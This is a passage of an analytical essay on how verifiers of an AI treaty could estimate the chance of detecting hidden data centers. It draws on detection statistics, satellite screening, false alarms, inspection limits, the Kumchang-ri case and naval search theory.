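The 10-megawatt threshold rests mainly on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier that judges whether a satellite image shows a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that their threshold comes from this analysis alone. Parshall also writes that satellites readily detect facilities above 10 megawatts, but he cites Koopmanschap and Barten, so his statement adds no new evidence.

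Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how the classifier works or how many sites above 10 megawatts it faced. A perfect score on five sites means much less than a perfect score on 300. Suppose the true miss probability is m. The chance of getting through n independent test sites without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. A common convention is to keep every value of m that would give a perfect score at least 5% of the time, so the largest value that survives satisfies:

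(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) ≈ −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a miss, the miss probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

| Test sites, all found | 3/n | Exact limit on the miss probability | A 10% prior after a null result, at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
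| 5 | 60% | 45% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

A verifier that wants to claim a 99% detection probability therefore needs about 300 test sites and no misses. If the search misses even one of n test sites, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Even 300 sites would be hard to assemble because the world has so few large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, presented as a probable undercount.

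The 3/n limit is deliberately pessimistic. If an analyst considers every miss probability equally likely before the test, the average miss probability afterward is 1/(n + 2), or about 3% when the search finds all 30 of 30 sites. That average is better for a best estimate of whether a hidden site exists. The 3/n limit suits an official who wants a figure that is unlikely to overstate how well the search works.

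Likewise, missing all four small sites doesn't prove that the classifier can't find any. A classifier that detected 53% of such sites would still miss four in a row 5% of the time. The test also included no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so we can't tell whether the classifier's performance changes at, say, 4 megawatts or 9.

All of these calculations assume independent trials on sites that resemble the target. Thirty buildings that one company built from the same plans are closer to one trial than to thirty. The classifier is also given images that someone has already chosen, while a verifier searching a country must first get a clear image of the right place. If the verifier's recent images cover 60% of the possible locations and it recognizes 95% of the data centers in them, its detection probability is 57%.

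### A search for sites that are not hiding

Epoch AI has carried out the most thorough public search so far. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. They then look for the site in satellite images and check the details against permits and company documents. Air-quality permits are particularly useful because they often list the number and capacity of the site's diesel backup generators.

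In one case, the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. The researchers learned that some were in Madison County, searched images of the area and found a large patch of newly cleared land. The buildings there matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana, which confirmed the find. The researchers distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory by its combination of cooling units with fans, rows of generators and a substation.

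Once analysts have located a site, they can estimate its power from the number and size of its fans. Where another figure was available for comparison, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. So a verifier that has found a large, ordinary data center can judge its size fairly well.

Epoch AI estimates that its catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In November 2025, 404 Media reported coverage of 15%. If the detection probability is 46%, a site's absence from the catalog would lower a 10% prior probability that it exists to 5.7%, compared with 8.6% if the detection probability is 15%.

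However, the coverage figure is a poor substitute for a detection probability because it measures capacity, and a few giant sites hold much of it. Suppose a country has one site with 900,000 chips and 90 sites with 10,000 each. A catalog that lists only the largest site would cover half the chips but about 1% of the sites.

Epoch AI also gives priority to large sites, mostly in the United States, and with some exceptions includes only those that began operating in 2024 or later. Some of the missing capacity is therefore at sites it never looked for, and a determined search would find more. The rise from 15% to 46% in about a year probably came more from extra work than from sharper satellite images.

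However, most of the leads came from people who had no reason to keep quiet. The owner of a secret site won't announce it or apply for a public permit. Epoch AI's accidental discoveries are more relevant to a search without leads. For example, Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while examining a nearby Meta site in Ohio. A count of how many such neighbors they noticed, and how many they overlooked, would be better evidence of how well a search finds hidden sites than the coverage figure is.

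Epoch AI acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Some large buildings also lack the most useful clue, obvious cooling fans outside, even when no one is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard data center has no such fans, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips and probably draws more than 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

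### Testing the search on disguised sites

Tests on known data centers tend to overstate how well a search would do against hidden ones, partly because researchers can test only on sites that someone has already found, which are likely to be the conspicuous ones. A classifier could score 100% on such a test even if half of all data centers were unrecognizable from above, because that half might never be included.

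Owners who want to hide a data center will also remove whatever searchers look for. FAS notes that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. That rule is sensible for ordinary buildings, but an owner could exploit it by parking trucks outside a data center. Water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates the substation may too, so putting either indoors would not look suspicious. Most of the features FAS describes come from American sites run by leading AI developers, so an unfamiliar design elsewhere might escape notice even without deliberate disguise.

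A verifier can make the problem explicit by splitting its detection probability in two. If w is the chance that the owner disguises the site well, then:

d = (1 − w) × d(open) + w × d(disguised)

Suppose the search detects 95% of undisguised sites in tests but would find only 30% of well-disguised ones, and there is an 80% chance that the owner uses a good disguise. The overall detection probability is then 43%. A failed search would lower a 10% prior to 6.0%, whereas an analyst who relied on the tests alone would report 0.6%. Even if hundreds more tests showed that the search always finds undisguised sites, the posterior would fall only from 6.0% to 5.9%.

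d(disguised) is the number worth measuring, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as under-investigated. A verifier could study it by having a red team, a group that plays the opponent, set up disguised sites. Searchers would then look for them without knowing where they were, how many there were or whether any existed. The test area should contain plenty of ordinary buildings, so that searchers can't score well by flagging everything.

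Small trials need not be expensive, since a 16-chip site is two servers and their cooling. For larger sites, the red team could replace the chips with banks of electric heaters that draw the same power and give off the same heat. Builders already use these to test the power and cooling systems of new data centers. The red team could spend even less by editing the cooling equipment out of satellite pictures and seeing whether analysts still recognize the building, although this would test only one part of the search.

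Even a small trial would improve on guesswork. If searchers found 12 out of 20 disguised sites, the best estimate of the detection probability would be 60%, with a 95% range of about 36% to 81%. A failed search for a site with that kind of disguise would then lower a 10% prior to between 2.1% and 6.6%. The range is wide, but it would rule out the views that disguise never works and that it always works.

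The trials would have to cover several kinds of disguise, since 20 versions of the same fake warehouse would mostly measure how well searchers detect fake warehouses. The red team should also have a budget and enough time to prepare, as a government would. Even then, a rival with years to plan may think of a better disguise. Real cases of concealment help a little. Utilities have caught thousands of secret cannabis farms and crypto mines, but few of their owners had a state's resources.

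## False alarms and how sensitive a search should be

A search that flags every building in the country has a detection probability of 100%, but the verifier learns nothing from it, because inspectors would still have to visit every building.

Less extreme searches have a milder version of the same problem. Analysts can combine the evidence on each candidate site, such as its cooling equipment and power use, into a score and flag every site that scores above a detection threshold. A lower threshold catches more hidden data centers, because a well-disguised one may score only slightly higher than an ordinary building. But it also flags more ordinary buildings, which raises the false alarm rate.

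A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection probability against the false alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the search flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A search that flagged places at random would follow the straight diagonal between those corners, and a better search has a curve further above that line. Changing the threshold moves the verifier to another point on the same curve, so raising the detection probability without also raising the false alarm rate takes better evidence, such as sharper images.

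Suppose the scores of ordinary buildings follow a bell curve, and those of hidden data centers follow another of the same width, centered 3.6 standard deviations higher. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, a threshold t gives:

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

detection probability = 1 − Φ(t − 3.6)

The table applies these formulas to 20,000 candidate sites, one of which is a hidden data center.

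| Detection probability | False alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.015% | 3 | 14% |
| 80% | 0.28% | 57 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 1% | 200 | 0.45% |
| 99% | 10% | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| 99.9% | 30% | 6,000 | 0.02% |

A search with 90% detection and a 1% false alarm rate can still produce far more false alarms than real ones. If one of 20,000 buildings is a hidden data center, the search will produce on average about 200 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so the chance that a flagged site is the real one is less than 0.5%. The flag is still strong evidence because it multiplies the odds by 90, but that only raises them from 1:19,999 to about 1:222. If the verifier thinks there is only a 10% chance that the country has a hidden site at all, the chance that a flagged site is real falls to about 0.05%.

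False alarms also rise faster as a search becomes more sensitive. Going from 80% to 90% detection adds about 140 false alarms, while going from 90% to 99% adds 1,800.

### Look-alikes at each size

The number of false alarms depends on how many places resemble a hidden data center. Pilz and Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Both are 70% ranges. For the largest sites, they added up what big technology companies report and checked the total against the industry's power consumption. They expected to have missed many smaller company-owned data centers and many in China.

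Their count of large sites is probably too low by now. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that the biggest cloud and internet companies ran 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025, with almost 800 more on the way. It doesn't define "large" in megawatts, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

Most of these data centers do no AI work, but from above they look much like those that do. Cryptocurrency mines can also be mistaken for AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. They also list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants as steady users of power on this scale, but give no count of them.

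Another reason to include factories and warehouses on the list is that an owner might choose one as a disguise. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an ordinary industrial building is an easier hiding place than the seabed or a mine, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there. Pilz and Heim put the size of a typical warehouse at about 2,500 square meters, slightly more than the space needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

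| Smallest site that counts | Data centers worldwide | Other places with similar power use | False alarms at a 1% rate, from data centers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 110 to 225 | The largest crypto mines, smelters | 1 to 2 |
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Most crypto mines, paper mills, chip factories | 3 to 13 |
| 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores | 13 to 300 |
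| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Ordinary mid-size businesses | 100 to 300 |

At 0.1 megawatts, other businesses with similar power use far outnumber data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States has millions of these businesses. That is probably too high, because Parshall found only about 235,000 American sites that could mask 16 chips. By his five-to-one rule, masking that many chips takes an average load of around 130 kilowatts. A 1% false alarm rate across those sites would still produce about 2,350 false alarms in one country. The rate would probably be higher for small sites, which have fewer distinctive features.

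### Adding a second check

Screening in stages keeps down the number of visits inspectors have to make. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite images and public information to pick out suspect sites, which inspectors could then visit.

To estimate emissions, Xie, Bistline and colleagues did the remote part of such a screening in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers, picked out 451 candidates for AI use and found good site-level evidence for 181. These confirmed AI sites made up about 2% of the inventory but 40% of the candidates. The researchers left the other 270 candidates unresolved, because owners publish so little that a lack of evidence is only a weak sign that a site isn't used for AI. A verifier would need a visit or better data to clear those sites.

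Suppose a verifier screens the 20,000 sites by satellite, checks the power records of those it flags, and sends inspectors only to sites that look suspicious in both. If the two checks err independently, their detection probabilities multiply, and so do their false alarm rates. The last column assumes that the prior is 10% and that inspectors visit every remaining site and never miss a data center.

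| Satellite check (detection, false alarms) | Power check (detection, false alarms) | Combined detection | False alarms left to visit | Posterior if inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 1% | None | 90% | 200 | 1.1% |
| 90%, 1% | 90%, 1% | 81% | 2 | 2.1% |
| 99%, 10% | 90%, 1% | 89% | 20 | 1.2% |
| 99%, 10% | 99%, 10% | 98% | 200 | 0.2% |

Adding a strict power check to a strict satellite check removes almost all the false alarms, and a site flagged by both has a 29% chance of being a hidden data center. But either check can miss a hidden data center, so the combined detection probability falls to 81%. The verifier can recover most of that loss by making the satellite check more sensitive and using the power records to screen the extra alarms. This gives nearly the same detection probability as the satellite check alone, with a tenth of the visits.

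The power check reduces false alarms because it can overrule the satellite check. Extra steps that can't overrule earlier ones add false alarms of their own. In the five-stage process model of Listner and colleagues, a 1% false alarm rate at each stage gives an overall rate of 4.9%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for some look-alikes. A crypto mine has large cooling fans and a flat load for the same reason a data center does. Most of the 137 American mines would probably fail both checks. A verifier could visit each mine once and cross it off the list, but its owner might later move AI chips in.

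### How many visits a state will accept

In principle, inspectors should visit a site if the probability that it contains a hidden data center, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the cost of the visit. If a visit costs a hypothetical $50,000 and a missed data center does $1 billion of harm, any site with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one is worth visiting. By this reasoning, the verifier could justify visiting any site that looked even slightly more suspicious than average.

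States are unlikely to allow that many visits. Inspectors interrupt work and may see commercial or military secrets, and a compliant state gains little from demonstrating its compliance 200 times. Listner and colleagues count a false alarm as a loss for both the state and the inspectorate. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year.

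With 18 visits and 200 alarms, the verifier's choice of sites matters more than the sensitivity of its satellites. If the satellites flag a real hidden data center 90% of the time and the verifier picks 18 of the flagged sites at random, the chance that it visits the data center is only about 8%. Finding nothing would then lower a 10% prior to 9.3%. An analyst who used the satellites' 90% detection rate for the whole search would report 1.1% instead.

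Visiting the 18 highest-scoring sites would be much better. It has the same effect as raising the threshold until only 18 alarms remain, which in the bell-curve example gives a detection probability of about 68% and a posterior of 3.4%.

### Real alarms that analysts dismiss

With 20,000 candidates and a 1% false alarm rate, even an innocent country is practically certain to set off some alarms. "We found nothing" therefore means that the verifier looked into the alarms, or ignored them, and accepted none as real. For the system as a whole:

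working detection probability = chance that the sensor flags the site × chance that someone follows up the alarm × chance that the follow-up recognizes the site

Analysts who have seen 100 false alarms will expect the next alarm to be false too, and they will nearly always be right. Hospitals have the same problem with bedside monitors and call it alarm fatigue. It can also affect governments. Israel raised its military readiness in the spring of 1973 for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. That October, its intelligence chiefs discounted the signs of a real attack until it was almost too late.

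If analysts dismiss half of all real alarms out of habit, a search whose sensor detects 90% of data centers will catch at most 45% of them. At that rate, finding nothing lowers a 10% prior to 5.8%. A more sensitive sensor could reduce the share caught even further, because the extra false alarms would give analysts more reason to dismiss the next alarm.

A verifier can measure how often this happens by slipping invented sites into its analysts' queue and counting how many the analysts recommend for inspection. Airports test their staff in a similar way with dummy weapons.

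### Kumchang-ri

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear weapons program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. By 1998 American officials suspected that it was building a secret underground nuclear facility near the village of Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometers from its known nuclear center at Yongbyon.

NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* traces the suspicion to satellite photographs from 1989 that showed tunnels and pipelines. The suspicion grew when analysts learned that the military crew that built Yongbyon was also working at Geumchang-ri. Heaps of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied its cooling water. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that in October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed North Korea would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

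All of this was consistent with a secret reactor, but much of it could also have had another explanation. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the US State Department, pointed out in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that North Korea puts many kinds of facilities underground. He blamed the press reports on leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to influence policy, and urged the government to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

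Getting access took months. North Korea first asked for $300 million, which the United States refused to pay. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes the March 1999 deal, in which the United States offered a project to improve North Korea's potato harvest. By then the suspicion had already done political damage, because members of Congress had threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil.

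It is less clear whether the United States also gave food aid in exchange for the visit. NTI reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons after the inspection, worth about $300 million, although Washington denied any connection. The United States announced 400,000 tons of that on May 17, the day before its team set out. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* gives 600,000 tons as the total for the year and notes that the United States had donated 500,000 tons in 1998, before it had any access. The United States would probably have sent much of the food without the visit.

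The team had 14 members and spent a week in the country. That is about 100 person-days for one alarm, so handling 200 alarms the same way would take almost 20,000. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the official statement, which says the team crisscrossed the tunnels for two days, measuring and filming. It found mostly bare rock and no indication that anyone had ever installed equipment.

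After the visit, the US government concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plant for extracting plutonium, finished or under construction. The tunnels were also the wrong size and layout for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon.

It was much weaker evidence about North Korea's intentions. The State Department's spokesman said construction had not reached the stage when anyone would expect to see nuclear equipment. The tunnels would have been empty whether or not North Korea planned to install a plant later, so their emptiness had a likelihood ratio close to one. Their layout was better evidence against such a plan, but the US government acknowledged that the site could support a nuclear facility after substantial modifications.

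Skeptics suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out, because satellite images had shown more vehicles and people there before the visit. The long negotiations gave it time to do so, but the bare rock makes this explanation unlikely. A second American team found the tunnels still empty and unfinished in May 2000, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

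Neither visit was good evidence about the rest of the country. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret program to enrich uranium, and in 2010 it showed American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

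## Dividing the search effort

Inspectors with limited time must choose how much of it to spend at each suspected site. Search theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with this choice, grew out of the hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. In 1942 the US Navy set up a group of scientists under the physicist Philip Morse to work on the problem, and the mathematician Bernard Koopman joined it a year later. *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001) credits Koopman with the subject's foundation in probability and the first results on how best to divide a fixed amount of effort.

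Koopman's planner starts with a map of how likely the object is to be in each location, a curve that relates search effort to the chance of detection, and a limited amount of effort. The planner then works out how much effort to put into each part of the map to maximize the chance of finding the object.

### Sweep width and coverage

A patrol plane's crew may miss a submarine almost directly below and spot another many kilometers away. Sweep width, W, summarizes this uneven performance in one number. It is the width of a strip, centered on the plane's track, for which the crew misses as many objects inside the strip as it spots outside. On average, the crew therefore finds as many objects as a perfect sensor that sees everything within the strip and nothing beyond it.

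Planners have to measure sweep width in trials. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, suggests scattering dummy targets over a long band and sending an observer who doesn't know their locations down the middle. If the observer finds 30 of 100 targets in a band 10 kilometers wide, the sweep width is 30% of 10 kilometers, or 3 kilometers. Laboratory figures are a poor substitute for these trials. During World War II, the radar planes that hunted submarines had sweep widths a half to a third of what the manufacturers claimed, which Morse attributes to worn equipment and tired operators.

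A plane that flies a track of length L effectively sweeps an area of WL. Dividing this by the search area, A, gives the coverage, WL/A. At a coverage of 1, the plane has swept an area equal to A, although it may have swept some parts of the search area twice and others not at all.

A detection function converts coverage into a probability of detection. The best-known one is the random-search formula, which takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and the plane wanders across it. Divide the track into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so its chance of catching the object is WL/(nA). If the pieces lie at random relative to one another, the chance that all of them miss is:

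(1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ

As the pieces get shorter and n grows, this approaches exp(−WL/A), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability of detection is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−WL/A)

A perfect sensor that flies in exactly parallel lines, one sweep width apart, never covers the same water twice. Its probability of detection is WL/A, up to 100%, where W is the sweep width, L is the distance flown within the search area, and A is the size of that area.

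| Coverage | Perfect sensor, parallel lines | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% |

Most planned searches fall between the two columns. The exponential is the cautious choice because crews drift off course and detection fades gradually with distance. Morse argues that any random error in following the parallel lines lowers the chance of success to the exponential value, whatever equipment the searchers use. Frost and Stone treat it as the usual lower limit for a search that tries to spread its effort evenly, though an aimless search could do worse.

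For a verifier, the choice of formula matters most after a failed search. At a coverage of 1, an analyst who assumed the search followed perfect parallel lines would lower a 10% prior to zero, while one who used the random-search formula would lower it to 3.9%.

Satellites can photograph a whole country, so a search for data centers is more likely to run short of analysts' time than of images. Another of Morse's examples, the search for a library book, fits this situation better. Someone looking for one book among N, shelved in no particular order, has a probability of about 1 − exp(−rt/N) of finding it within t minutes, where the search rate r is between 100 and 200 books a minute. False alarms, such as a similar title that needs a closer look, lower r but don't seem to change the shape of the curve.

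Suppose a team of analysts effectively clears 200 buildings a day and has 20,000 to check. After 100 days it would have a 63% chance of having found a hidden data center, and after 300 days a 95% chance. A team that worked through a strict checklist would reach 100% in 100 days, but only if it recognized every data center at first sight.

### Where the next unit of effort should go

In a random search, the first unit of coverage adds 63 percentage points to the chance of detection and the next adds only 23. Because returns diminish in this way, the best way to divide effort is to put each unit where it adds most to the probability of success.

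Suppose a lost object has a 60% chance of being in a northern area, a 30% chance of being in a southern area of the same size, and a 10% chance of being elsewhere, out of reach. The searchers have two units of effort, each enough for a coverage of 1 in one area. At first, a little effort in the north adds twice as much to the chance of finding the object as the same effort in the south, so they begin in the north. After 0.69 units, they would have had a 50% chance of finding an object there, so the two areas are now equally promising. They should divide the remaining 1.31 units evenly, for totals of about 1.35 in the north and 0.65 in the south.

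| Effort in the north | Effort in the south | Chance of finding the object |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 52% |
| 1.35 | 0.65 | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 0 | 2 | 26% |

If the best search fails, the probabilities become about 38% for the north, 38% for the south and 24% for elsewhere. The probability for elsewhere more than doubles, even though nobody has looked there, because the searchers have partly ruled out the north and south. Rescue planners call this share "Rest of the World" (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003, *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*). It is easy to leave off a map, and a planner who does so will keep sending people back to the same two areas.

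When areas differ in size, the one most likely to hold the target isn't always the best place to start. In one of Morse's examples, the target has a 40% chance of being in a small area and a 60% chance of being in one four times as large. The small area has a higher probability per square kilometer, so a searcher who can make only a little effort should use all of it there.

In the example, the best split beats an even one by only two percentage points, and that advantage depends on the map being right. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) distinguishes the success rate a planner calculates using the map from the real one, which depends on where the object actually is. The plan above has a 74% chance of finding an object if it is in the north, 48% if it is in the south and none if it is elsewhere. If the planner had confused the two areas,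 and the object really had a 60% chance of being in the south and a 30% chance of being in the north, this plan would succeed only 51% of the time, compared with 57% for an even split. A verifier with little confidence in its map should probably stay close to an even split.

When analysts disagree about the map, planners usually average the analysts' maps and then work out the best plan. Hong shows that working out the best plan for each map and averaging the plans sometimes gives a better real chance of success, although the chance calculated from the averaged map can never be higher.

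Careful planning can bring larger gains than the example suggests. In the 1970s the US Navy introduced a computer program for planning searches for Soviet submarines in the Pacific. Frost and Stone report that searches planned with the program succeeded twice as often as those staff planned by hand. The program also modeled the submarines' movements and used reports from underwater sensors, so better division of effort explains only part of the improvement.

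### From patches of sea to types of site

A verifier can use the same rule with types of hiding place, or regions of a country, instead of patches of sea. The map then also needs an entry for the possibility that no hidden data center exists, which doesn't arise in the search for a lost submarine.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The chance that a state has one hidden site above the agreed size is set at 20%, and the search budget at $11 million. The third column gives the cost of each halving of the chance that a site of that type escapes detection, which is equivalent to using an exponential detection function.

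| Hiding place | Prior | Cost of halving the miss probability | Best spending | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial building | 8% | $4 million | $8 million | 2.2% |
| Remote site with its own power | 4% | $1 million | $3 million | 0.6% |
| Underground | 4% | $8 million | Nothing | 4.4% |
| Somewhere nobody has thought of | 4% | Impossible | Nothing | 4.4% |
| No hidden site | 80% | – | – | 88.4% |

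The verifier should start with remote sites because they are much cheaper to search, even though they are only half as likely as industrial buildings to hide the data center. After the first $1 million, remote sites and industrial buildings are equally good value. Once the verifier has spent $11 million in total, underground sites are equally good value too, so any further money should go to all three.

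This search has a 47.5% chance of finding a hidden site if one exists. If it fails, the probability of a hidden site falls from 20% to 11.6%, and about three-quarters of what remains is in places the verifier did not search. The probability of an underground site rises only from 4% to 4.4%, because most of the probability removed from industrial and remote sites goes to "no hidden site". In the search at sea, the probability of "elsewhere" rose much more because the object had to be somewhere.

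A verifier could also divide its effort among information channels, such as satellite images, power records and informants. Unlike areas, channels overlap, because one data center can show up in several of them. If two channels err independently and more work always helps, the exponential formula implies that the verifier should spend all its money on the cheaper one. But every real channel misses some sites no matter how much is spent on it. Satellites are of little use against a well-built underground site, for example, so money for finding one should go to informants or procurement records.

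Effort spent narrowing the search area can be worth more than effort spent searching it, since halving the area doubles the coverage. *The Theory of Search* (U.S. Coast Guard, 1996) gives the example of archaeologists, who study old writings and the local geology before they dig. Similarly, inspectors who can visit only 18 of 20,000 candidate buildings have less than a 0.1% chance of choosing the right one, but they have a 50% chance if an informant can narrow the list to 36.

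Acton (2009) treats the search for a secret uranium enrichment plant in North Korea as a problem in Bayesian inference, and also considers the politics of inspections. He reaches a similar view, suggesting that the right to inspect undeclared facilities may be of limited use without detailed intelligence about where the plant is. Negotiators of an AI agreement should therefore probably not use all their bargaining power to get extra visits if they could get better access to the records inspectors use to decide where to go.

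### When to stop

People searching for a lost submarine know that it exists, even if they stop because the search is no longer worth the cost. A verifier may be spending money looking for a data center that doesn't exist, and each failed search makes this more likely.

If the only purpose is to find a site, the search should continue as long as the expected benefit of the next $1 million exceeds its cost, which is the same test as for a single visit. Suppose again that finding a site is worth $1 billion. In the example, after the first $11 million, the next million has a little under a 0.4% chance of finding one. It is therefore worth almost $4 million, and the search should continue. The search should stop at about $37 million, when the probability of a hidden site has fallen to 6.5%. If the verifier had known from the start that a site existed, with the same relative odds for each hiding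 place, it should have kept searching until it had spent about $94 million.

This rule can stop a search too early, because a verifier also wants reassurance. Suppose a government would leave the agreement unless the probability of a hidden site fell below 5%. Getting there would cost about $75 million. No amount of money would bring it below 4.8%, because the hiding places nobody has thought of remain. If a share u of the prior p lies beyond the verifier's reach, the lowest possible posterior is:

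pu / (1 − p + pu)

With p and u both at 20%, searching the known places more thoroughly cannot lower the probability below 4.8%. To go lower, the verifier has to reduce u. It could ask a red team to invent new hiding places, or recruit informants, who might report a kind of site that no analyst had imagined.

Nuclear inspectors have also asked when a search is thorough enough. The IAEA draws up an annual plan for each state that takes account of its nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. *How Much is Enough?*, by Renda, Cojazzi and Kim of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how the agency should divide its planned effort between fieldwork and headquarters analysis. It covers the risk that a state diverts declared material, misuses a declared plant or runs an undeclared one. An agency that underestimates a state's capabilities may miss a violation or find it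 too late.

*How Much is Enough?* compares published approaches to planning safeguards with a framework based on the theory of optimal search and stopping. It identifies common features and gaps in the approaches, and illustrates how inspectors could make more use of search theory. But the comparison is qualitative and the paper proposes no formal model, so it doesn't establish how much searching is enough. To calculate a stopping point, the agency would need the probabilities of detecting undeclared plants, which Listner and colleagues were trying to estimate.

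### Assumptions that fail for data centers

Koopman's basic method assumes that the object's location doesn't depend on the search. That is reasonable for a lost ship, but the owner of a secret data center would try to learn how the verifier spends its money. In the example, an owner who knew the spending plan would build underground, where the verifier spends nothing. The chance of detection would then be zero instead of the 47.5% calculated for the plan.

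Frost and Stone call a search two-sided when the target also chooses a strategy, and such problems usually require game theory. *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (Canty and Avenhaus, 1996) treats the division of inspections within a state as such a game. Its solution gives each location a probability of inspection that depends on how important the inspectorate judges it to be. An owner who knows these probabilities still can't be sure which locations inspectors will visit.

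The exponential formula also assumes that each pass has an independent chance of finding the object, but a good disguise can defeat the same satellite every time. Hong proves that the real chance of success approaches 100% in a long enough search, but only if the true location is on the map and the detection function has no ceiling below 100%. If no amount of effort could reveal 20% of the sites in industrial buildings, the lowest possible posterior in the example would rise from 4.8% to 6.5%.

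Another difficulty is that the theory assumes the detection function is known. Even rescue services, which can run tests with dummies in the water, have trouble measuring how well new sensors detect objects. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Evaluating Search Effectiveness* lists the lack of an adequate way to evaluate AI object detection as an obstacle to search planning. A verifier that used AI to scan satellite images would have the same problem.

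Finally, the example assumes that the verifier can move money freely between types of search. In practice, a treaty may cap the number of visits, and money budgeted for satellites can't be spent on informants. In a passage quoted by Frost and Stone, Koopman acknowledged that real operations have constraints that "defy precise mathematical formulation". He still thought the theoretical optimum was useful for judging whether a practical plan was unreasonably poor. For example, if the verifier spent all $11 million on remote sites because they were the easiest to search, it would have only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, less than half the chance it would have if it divided the same money optimally.

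## What searches for lost submarines and aircraft teach

Planners have used search theory to look for several wrecks, and whenever searchers found one, they could check how accurate the probability map had been. They found the submarine USS Scorpion in 1968 and Air France Flight 447 in 2011, but they are still looking for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. In all three cases, analysts had to work out what a failed search implied about where to look next.

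### USS Scorpion

The American nuclear submarine Scorpion sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy put John Craven in charge of the analysis group for the search. According to INFORMS (2017), a professional society for operations research, Craven had worked with the analyst Tony Richardson two years earlier on the search for a hydrogen bomb lost in the sea off Spain. Craven called on Richardson again, and Richardson brought Lawrence Stone, a mathematician who had joined his firm the year before.

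Nobody knew what had happened to the submarine Scorpion, so experts wrote nine scenarios for its loss and weighted each by how credible they found it. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) describes how simulation turned these scenarios into a map of where the wreck might be. In this kind of simulation, a computer picks a scenario with probability proportional to its weight, adds random errors to quantities such as course and speed, and marks the grid cell where the submarine comes to rest. After thousands of runs, the share of simulated wrecks in a cell is the prior probability that the real wreck is there.

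For each cell, analysts on the scene kept estimating the chance that the search so far would have found the wreck if it were there. They called this the local effectiveness probability. Multiplying it by the cell's prior probability and adding up the results for all cells gives the chance that the whole search would have succeeded by then.

Suppose one cell has a prior of 20% and a local effectiveness of 75%, a second has 10% and 50%, and nobody has searched the rest. The search so far had a 20% chance of success. If it found nothing, both cells now have a probability of 6.25%, so the first is no longer a better place to look than the second.

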